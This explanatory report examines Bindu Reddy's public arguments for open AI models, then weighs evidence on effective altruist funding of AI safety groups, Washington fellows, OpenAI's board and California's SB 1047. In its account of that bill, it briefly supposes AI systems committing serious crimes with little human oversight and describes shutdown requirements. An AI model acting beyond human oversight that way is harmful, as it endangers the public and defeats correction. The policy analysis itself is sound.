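# Bindu Reddy's criticism of effective altruism and its influence on AI policy

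## What Bindu Reddy has said about effective altruism

Bindu Reddy, a prominent American advocate of open-source AI, is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI assistants and software agents to businesses. In her interviews and traceable posts, she makes an argument about open models and the fear of AI but says almost nothing about effective altruism itself. This record supports much less than the view attributed to her, which is that the charitable movement has used its money and members to steer AI companies and AI law.

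According to me.sh's profile page *Bindu Reddy*, Reddy was head of product for Google Apps from 2005 to 2009, then ran a start-up called Post Intelligence until its sale in 2017. She spent the next two years as a general manager for AI at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and has led Abacus.AI since April 2019. GeekWire's *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI* reports that the company has raised more than $90 million from backers including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

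Reddy's company, Abacus.AI, has a stake in both sides of the argument over open and closed models. An open-weight model, often called open source, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers pay to use it. Abacus.AI's product sends each part of a job to whichever model suits it, and in the GeekWire interview Reddy lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside the company's own fine-tuned ones. Abacus.AI is therefore a customer of the closed labs, and would presumably gain if free models became good enough to replace theirs.

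### The movement

Effective altruism began with the question of where a fixed amount of charitable money or working time does the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, describes it as a philosophy that combines compassion with evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help. The journalist Alex Shultz quotes this description in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), in fairness to the movement, before attacking it.

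Effective altruism at first focused mostly on global poverty. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, profiles an academic there named Berkey who still follows this approach. He travels by train or bus, eats cheaply and gives what he saves to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to poor people. The magazine calls him part of an old guard. The faction that now dominates the movement has a more ambitious project, and this faction grew during the 2010s as the movement won over rich people in technology.

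One of those donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed billions of dollars to Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and is the largest funder linked to the movement. Another, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, adopted the idea of "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, another critical account, blames him for much of the movement's fall in public esteem.

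The turn towards AI was well under way before FTX failed. Techdirt dates it to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area. The Carnegie Endowment, in a biographical page on one of the funder's founders, puts Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic backers of work on AI risk from 2015. The same page also lists grants for vaccines, housing reform and farm animals. The movement turned to AI because of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. If advanced AI carries even a modest chance of such an outcome, the movement reasons, a dollar spent on lowering that chance can do more good than a dollar spent on bed nets. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will consider that dollar wasted, or harmful if it pays for restrictions on useful technology.

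### What Reddy argues

Reddy is in the second camp. "I was initially sympathetic to AI safety concerns", she told GeekWire in early 2026, before explaining that the predicted disasters had not arrived. The interview is promotional, with friendly questions and no involvement from GeekWire's newsroom. KDnuggets' *Bindu Reddy* (2026), published in February, is a sponsored profile. Both reliably show the position Reddy wants to be known for, but they are poor evidence of whether it is right.

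Reddy bases her case on the track record of past warnings. She says OpenAI once refused to open-source GPT-3, an early language model, calling it "too dangerous". Far stronger models are now free to download. In the version the KDnuggets profile quotes, she writes, "There has literally been no danger whatsoever!" The profile does not date the remark, but the remark begins "Three years ago" and GPT-3 came out in 2020, so she probably wrote it in 2023. This is her most consistent argument, and she repeats it about newer models in the 2026 interview.

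The history is slightly off. The model OpenAI held back for fear of misuse in February 2019 was GPT-2, and the company released it in full that November. GPT-3 did stay closed, but OpenAI said it sold access both for commercial reasons and so that it could cut off abusers. These corrections do little to weaken her argument, and GPT-2 is if anything a better example for it, because OpenAI reversed its decision within the year.

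"No danger whatsoever" is harder to defend, and KDnuggets itself reports that Reddy recognises deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic bias as risks of powerful AI. Read charitably, she means that there was no danger of catastrophe, which was fair for the models she had in mind. But people who worry about existential risk mostly worry about systems much more capable than GPT-3, so they could have agreed all along that GPT-3 was harmless. Still, repeated false alarms should lower trust in the people who raised them. Both points seem right, but how much weight the second deserves depends on who raised each alarm and what exactly they predicted, which Reddy does not discuss. She also leaves out that a lab can later release a model it wrongly withheld, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

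Her second argument is about control. She told GeekWire that a business relying only on closed models is at the mercy of its supplier for prices and terms, and she compares the likely result to the control a few companies have over mobile app stores. This is an ordinary argument about competition, and she is well placed to make it because she buys from those suppliers. It is in slight tension with another of her views, reported by KDnuggets, that large corporations have strong incentives to deal with AI's harms themselves because they fear a backlash. One can hold both views, but that requires explaining why market pressure would restrain big companies on deepfakes but not on prices.

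Reddy's third argument is that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek give away strong models that developers everywhere build on, so American labs that stay closed lose that audience. She argues that this leads to a weaker dollar, a collapse in venture capital and stocks, and China as the sole superpower. The claim about losing developers is plausible, but she offers no evidence in either piece for the later steps. She says "the real existential risk isn't AI becoming too powerful" but falling behind. Safety advocates use "existential risk" to mean a threat to humanity's future, and a country can lose its economic lead without creating one, so her statement is better read as a claim about priorities than as a rebuttal.

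Reddy expects AI to automate most white-collar work between 2026 and 2028, and robots to take over manual work by 2030. Her view of the speed and size of the change is close to that of many people whose fears she dismisses. She does not say AI is overhyped, and with these forecasts she could not consistently argue, as some critics of effective altruism do, that talk of catastrophe is marketing for a mediocre technology.

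### The occasions for a criticism of the movement

Neither the GeekWire interview nor the KDnuggets profile mentions effective altruism. If Reddy has criticized it, she did so in her posts on X, where she has had several obvious occasions to do so.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Roberts (2023) discussed the firing in *Fortune* alongside Bankman-Fried's fall a year earlier, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that two of the directors had worked in the effective altruism movement. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, left for Anthropic. That year, California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill on safety duties and liability for developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin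 Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Roll Call, 2024).

Reddy may well have posted about all three, but no quotation with a date and a checkable source has turned up for any of them. Without the wording, it is unclear whether she blamed the movement, its donors, particular directors or nobody. Other people's remarks could easily be mistaken for hers. For instance, Fortune (2024) attributes the jibe "EA just doing EA things", about SB 1047, to Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who was responding to a list of the bill's supporters. Reddy may agree with Tan, but his remark is not evidence of what she said.

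Reddy's only traceable post that comes near the subject dates from 12 March. The me.sh page gives no year, but the post mentions GPT-5.4, which places it in 2026. Reddy writes that OpenAI "can't catch a break" and that "All the fan boys have defected and are simping for Anthropic". Anthropic is the AI company that critics most often tie to effective altruism. When it went public in November 2026, Shultz complained that the flotation had made millionaires and billionaires of many staff who belonged to the movement or sympathized with it. In her post, Reddy treats Anthropic as a competitor whose product people currently like, and she doesn't mention its ties to the movement. She has also recommended Anthropic's work herself. In the KDnuggets profile, she calls its Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading closed model, "my old faithful".

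In another X post on the page, from the same date, Reddy predicts that Amazon will ban all AI-assisted code changes within weeks, and gives no source or reasoning. Posts like this are good evidence of what she believed on a given day, but they seldom contain an argument that anyone could check. A post about effective altruism in the same style would need supporting evidence from elsewhere.

### Three claims

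The view that goes under Reddy's name runs together three claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. Donors and members of the movement have bought influence inside AI labs and in Washington.
2. Groups that those donors fund were behind bills such as SB 1047.
3. The movement acts as a lobby, out of self-interest or out of ideology, and not as a disinterested charity.

Reddy makes none of the three claims in her sourced statements. The closest she comes to the first is her complaint that OpenAI would not release its models, but she speaks only of the company's decision and doesn't mention donors or board members. Establishing that claim would require evidence of grants and appointments, and some sign that they changed decisions. None of her sourced statements addresses the second claim. Her general case for open models would give her a reason to oppose a bill that made releasing them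 riskier, but that isn't evidence about who wrote the bill.

The third has the most support in Reddy's statements, but it comes in two conflicting versions. When she warns of AI monopolies, she makes part of a self-interest charge, that closed labs profit if everyone else is too frightened to release a model. She does not say that safety advocates spread the fear for that purpose. When she warns against being "paralyzed by hypothetical scenarios", she describes people who sincerely believe in a danger that she thinks is imaginary. Sincere believers might push for rules that cost them money, while a self-interested lobby would not, so evidence of such a push could support the second version and count against the first. Reddy could also be accused of self-interest, since her company has a stake in cheap open models.

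## Has effective altruist money shaped AI labs and Washington policy?

The charge that effective altruists have bought influence over AI holds only if donors tied to the movement pay for much of the AI safety field, people they fund hold posts in labs, think tanks and government, and those people have changed decisions. Critics usually document the money and the posts, which is fairly easy, and leave readers to assume the effect on decisions. But a donor could fund a hundred people in Washington without changing policy, if those people lost every argument or won only the ones they would have won without the funding.

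### The money

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, bringing more people into the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

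The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The funder's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

These are research organisations, and policy grants are more relevant to criticism of the movement's influence in Washington. The post gives no total for those grants, but some individual sums are public. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. These grants made up nearly all of the think tank's funding.

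Donors tied to effective altruism pay for much of the AI safety field. It is harder to say whether they pay for most of it, because AI companies also employ safety researchers and rarely publish what they spend on them.

### Fellows in Washington

The best-known example of donor-funded staff in government is the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in government offices. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the fellowship notorious.

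The programme began under Open Philanthropy's own name. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications from people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, with or without policy experience. Successful applicants first went through training, which for the congressional track meant three weeks full-time in Washington. They then looked for a host, with coaching and introductions from the programme. Hosts decided whether to take them, and anyone who found no place dropped out. Fellows worked full-time in the host's office, usually for a year with the option of a second, and the listed duties for those in Congress included "drafting legislation". The host did not have to pay them, because Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation.

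Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for this first cohort. The people running the programme, who had started as its consultants, then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate nonprofit to pay fellows directly. The institute was not financially independent. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that it received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Much of its other funding came through charities that pass on other people's donations, so the original source is unclear.

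By the time of Politico's investigation, more than a dozen fellows were at work. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had one. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require a licence for companies developing advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees and at think tanks. An old federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

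Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon neither screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk nor directed them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot's claim about placement fits the published procedure, in which fellows and hosts chose each other. His claim about screening needs some qualification. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A programme that recruits people already interested in a danger will still probably send Congress more people who worry about it than a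 random selection of engineers would.

There is little evidence that the fellows changed any legislation. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior staff and that the senator made the decisions. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office is the most suggestive case because it would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Congress never passed the plan, and by spring 2024 both leaders of the House task force on AI were publicly doubting the case for strict rules on advanced models.

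Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote or vote that a fellow changed. Staff work is mostly invisible, so this doesn't prove the fellows had no effect. They may also have more influence later. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic funder's account, reports that every fellow who finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

### The executive order and other decisions

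A stronger case concerns RAND, a large policy research institute, and the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the case in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico investigation that found RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel in September 2023.

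The letter is openly partisan, and much of it accuses the administration of censorship. But RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had already acknowledged that RAND helped with the order. The dispute is over how much it helped. A RAND spokesperson said it gave initial recommendations for some provisions.

Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. It gave another $10.5 million in October, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny could spend all three sums at his discretion. RAND says its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. Even so, this case comes closest to a complete link between the donor and a government text.

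The details of the order would quite possibly have been different without the money, because somebody had to draft the reporting rules and RAND had people ready to do it. But Matheny had held senior posts in the same White House until mid-2022 and would have had a hearing there without any grant. The effect was also short-lived, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In another case involving Matheny, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public records to show that, while working in the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so, unlike in the Horizon case, the donor was not paying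 for a government employee. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautions that donors often back people who already agree with them. Chip controls also had plenty of support from people who worried about China's military and had no interest in existential risk, so the policy probably did not depend on CSET's donor.

The clearest sign that safety groups changed a vote comes from July 2025, when the Senate considered a ban on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a compromise supposed to spare child-safety rules. LawAI, a legal research group, then published an analysis suggesting that the compromise might not protect those rules, and advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

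Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, written that week, gives safety groups a lot of the credit but calls the result more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. It speculates that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. That seems right, since Blackburn was willing to make a deal until child safety came into question. Allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, were also lobbying her. Safety groups appear to influence policy when stronger allies want the same thing, but they fall well short of controlling it.

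### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board is a clearer test because its directors made a decision by a vote whose count is known. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee then at CSET, joined the same year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, had long-standing ties to effective altruism and a post at RAND.

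On 17 November 2023 these two joined Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in dismissing Altman. The board's statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As examples, Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Two months earlier, a law firm's review for OpenAI had concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In both accounts the main complaint was about honesty, which a director with no view on existential risk could share.

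Many people blamed effective altruism anyway. The news site Semafor counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to it and described Sutskever as sympathetic. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the next day in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. Lovely agrees that Toner and McCauley had deep ties, and says OpenAI was wrong to claim that none of its directors were effective altruists. But the only evidence on D'Angelo was having worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sitting on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and supposedly echoing the movement's concerns. D'Angelo's name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, where Toner's appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. As for Sutskever, Lovely points out that Alan Turing also worried about superintelligent machines. Two of the four people who fired Altman had co-founded multibillion-dollar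 companies, so the story that inexperienced idealists led the board astray doesn't fit very well.

Lovely is persuasive about blame but slightly understates the movement's influence. Four votes were the minimum for a majority on the six-member board, so Altman would have kept his job if either Toner or McCauley had refused, or if either D'Angelo or Sutskever had. The margin was that thin partly because three other directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced. The movement's presence on the board was therefore one necessary part of his removal, which is about as strong as evidence gets that it changed a decision.

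Altman returned after five days, during which nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and a planned sale of staff shares at an $86 billion valuation was in danger. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team suggests that safety staff had little power inside the company either. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team the following May, as the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, left. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share. Leike had a grievance, but a lab controlled by safety advocates would presumably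 have given its main safety team the computing power it had promised.

Staff pressure had more effect in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, and planned to give another $25 million. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that he withdrew the second gift partly because employees revolted. The employees had leverage because they were hard to replace, not because of philanthropy.

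In 2023 an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps choose the company's directors. But Anthropic's founders already shared many of the movement's worries about AI, so it is hard to find a decision that they would have made only under pressure from these two.

### Lobbying and election money

Influence also depends on what the other side spends. US law requires groups to report two kinds of spending, federal lobbying and independent election spending, and the side that spends more on one spends less on the other.

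POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from roughly $4.7 million a year earlier. On the safety side, Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund — Lobbying Spend* lists about $420,000 for all of 2025, or $105,000 a quarter, though the site's automated check could not confirm the figure. The fund's sister charity had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Policy, another safety group, spent $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. Together, the two groups spent about $180,000 a quarter, and the three companies' quarterly spending in 2025 was about 26 times that.

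| Type of spending | Period | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | A typical quarter of 2025 (estimate) | About $4.7 million (three companies) | About $0.18 million (two groups) |
| Independent election spending | 2026 elections, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

The lobbying ratio is rough. Counting other safety groups that lobby would narrow the gap, while counting Meta, Google and Microsoft would widen it enormously. The large companies are hard to include fairly because, as cainhillier explains in *Feeling the Elephant*, a single disclosure can combine AI with privacy, cloud computing and many other issues.

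Anthropic is also hard to place on the industry side because it lobbies for some safety rules. It spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Lobbying disclosures don't cover grants, the movement's main channel. Open Philanthropy's two gifts to RAND for AI work in 2023 came to $16 million, nearly as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025.

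The election figures come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses reports to the Federal Election Commission. They cover super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main industry super PAC is Leading the Future, whose largest donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It started with more than $100 million in backing (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), but its opponents spent more.

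Little of that $44.4 million can be shown to be effective altruist money. Gage traces it to Anthropic and its staff, other technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and does not list Coefficient Giving as a source. At least one donor on the safety side, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, is active in New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to give.

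Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit allied with the largest safety network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections. But Public First Action also passes money to super PACs without naming its donors, a practice that Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the total came from the movement, and critics have a fair complaint about that.

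It is also unclear what either side's spending achieved. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In November, Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered. Most of the Democrats backed by the Public First network won, and most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the party swing may explain the results better than the spending does.

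## Was SB 1047 an effective altruist bill?

SB 1047 was partly an effective altruist bill. A group whose sister charity had received about $12.5 million from Open Philanthropy helped write it, and AI safety organisations provided much of its early support. But the senator who introduced it had published an outline before that group joined, and some of its backers had no connection to the movement. Whether it was good law is a separate question, and its opponents' one strong argument on that was about open models.

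### What the bill required

The legislature passed SB 1047 as its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had amended it in August 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces that version. The bill applied only to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took over the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

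The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight. A catch-all clause covered similarly serious harms.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors had to check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72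 hours.

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and this requirement caused more alarm than any other provision. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. But the definition covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model that someone had already downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

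The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable just because a catastrophe happened. Only the attorney general could sue for breach of the safety duties. Penalties applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer that had spent $100 million faced a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation. A court could also award damages.

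Earlier versions of the bill were harsher. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists what changed that month. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, along with the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements and a rule requiring uniform prices. He replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with reasonable care, ended penalties for violations that neither caused nor threatened harm, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuners. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and presents the changes as responsiveness, but they are real and most of them favoured developers. A coalition of trade groups still called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and beyond repair in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators later in August.

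### Who wrote it and who paid them

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, seems to have become interested in AI risk through people he met socially. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quotes a *New York Times* report that he attended "A.I. salons" in the city in 2023. The blogger adds that his own former girlfriend once explained AI risk to a state senator and heard months later that he had taken it seriously. Much of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it is better evidence of how they saw the campaign than of what their opponents were doing.

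In September 2023 Wiener published an "intent bill", which set out aims without detailed rules. According to Calvin's August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, Wiener then looked for groups to help turn it into full legislation. He found the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (Calvin's employer), Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Calvin says that the three groups put "technical meat on the bones" and that Wiener was deeply involved in the details.

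The policy writer Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, gives the Center for AI Safety a much bigger role. Ball writes that the center drafted the bill "in all but name" and that its director, Dan Hendrycks, was the intellectual force behind it. The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Calvin admits to helping with the drafting, and Ball quotes him saying that the center set up its Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. The accounts disagree about whether Wiener was directing the experts or following them. The available evidence doesn't settle this, though the intent bill supports the view that he was directing them.

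Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have published records of four grants to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records $5.2 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records $1.4 million in February 2023, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records $4 million in April. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes the last grant, $1.9 million in October 2023, as an exit grant, meaning a final payment to a group the funder is about to stop supporting.

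The exit grant supports both sides of the argument. Open Philanthropy was withdrawing from the center four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would be surprising if it planned to pass a law through the center. But the grant covered about a year of operating costs, and so most of the time the bill was pending. All four grants also went to the research charity, while the bill's sponsor was the Action Fund, whose funding sources are less clear.

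The other two sponsors fit the critics' account less well. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth group, in 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that in 2023 Revanur named the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar as its main funders. As of 2026, the group, now called Encode, lists the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Both give heavily to work on existential risk, so Encode has moved closer to the safety donors, but the list doesn't show who funded it in 2024.

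Economic Security California Action is a progressive group concerned with who benefits from the economy. It belongs to a network that grew out of the Economic Security Project. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped to launch that project, according to InfluenceWatch's *Economic Security Project Action*. Ford Foundation's *Economic Security Project, Inc* (2023) records a $1 million grant to the project for work on public options. The California group wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and its February 2024 press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access*, puts CalCompute ahead of safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, "some kind of deal" combined the group's wish list with "ours". The word "ours" supports Ball, since it shows that people in the safety movement considered the rest of the bill their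 own.

Ball also argues that the movement had cultivated Wiener for years. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. This shows that Wiener and the funder had allies in common, but it is weak evidence about his views on AI, because a politician can accept a housing group's help without adopting its donor's opinions on other issues.

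Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group opposed to the bill, made the case more briefly in From the New World. Chau wrote that the Center for AI Safety had written the bill and had links to three donors to the movement, Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The grants support the link to Moskovitz. But Chau's summary omits the bill's other two sponsors, whose involvement is the best evidence that the bill did not have a single author.

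The bill's content also suggests compromise, since the movement would probably have asked for more if it had written the law itself. Ball says that the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability or government testing, none of which the bill contained.

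### Supporters and opponents

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists 36 registered supporters, besides the bill's sponsors, as of June 2024. About a dozen were AI safety groups, including Redwood Research, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Several others were small technology companies. But the list also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and a chapter of the progressive network Indivisible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that is usually wary of technology regulation, offered to support the bill if it was amended.

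Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA later came out in favour of the bill. Astral Codex Ten said the union's letter to the governor seemed mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. Ball similarly wrote after the veto that some of the actors who backed the bill dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Effective altruists had some part in recruiting the actors. Encode brought in more than a hundred union members, and Astral Codex Ten describes one prominent supporter, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, as a long-time effective altruist. He is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman. Still, a union that wants to protect its members' work has its own reasons to support an AI bill without being paid.

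The opponents were just as mixed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic was neutral at first and obtained many of the changes it asked for. In August it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some Democratic members of Congress also objected, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Chau quotes a complaint from House Science Committee Democrats that the bill was "skewed towards addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Their complaint is close to Reddy's own view of AI risk, though they regularly vote for regulation.

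Ball's claim that almost everyone relevant outside the effective altruism community opposed SB 1047 is therefore wrong. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. Polls also favoured the bill, though the results depended heavily on the wording. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians supported it by 62% to 25% when people from both sides had agreed on a neutral description.

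The 228 names on the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto don't include Reddy or anyone who lists Abacus.AI as an employer. Her absence doesn't show that she was neutral, because organisers were still adding names and opponents circulated other letters. Others did make the argument that people attribute to her. Ron Williams, chief executive of the AI company Kindo, wrote beside his signature that funding from "Effective Altruism cult leaders" tainted the bill. Most of the other comments were about start-ups, innovation and open models.

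### The effect on open models

Many of those who signed predicted that the bill would kill open-source AI. A convenient test of that prediction is Smaug-72B, an open-weight model that Reddy's company, Abacus.AI, released in February 2024. Abacus.AI had fine-tuned it from another company's version of Qwen-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen-72B has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

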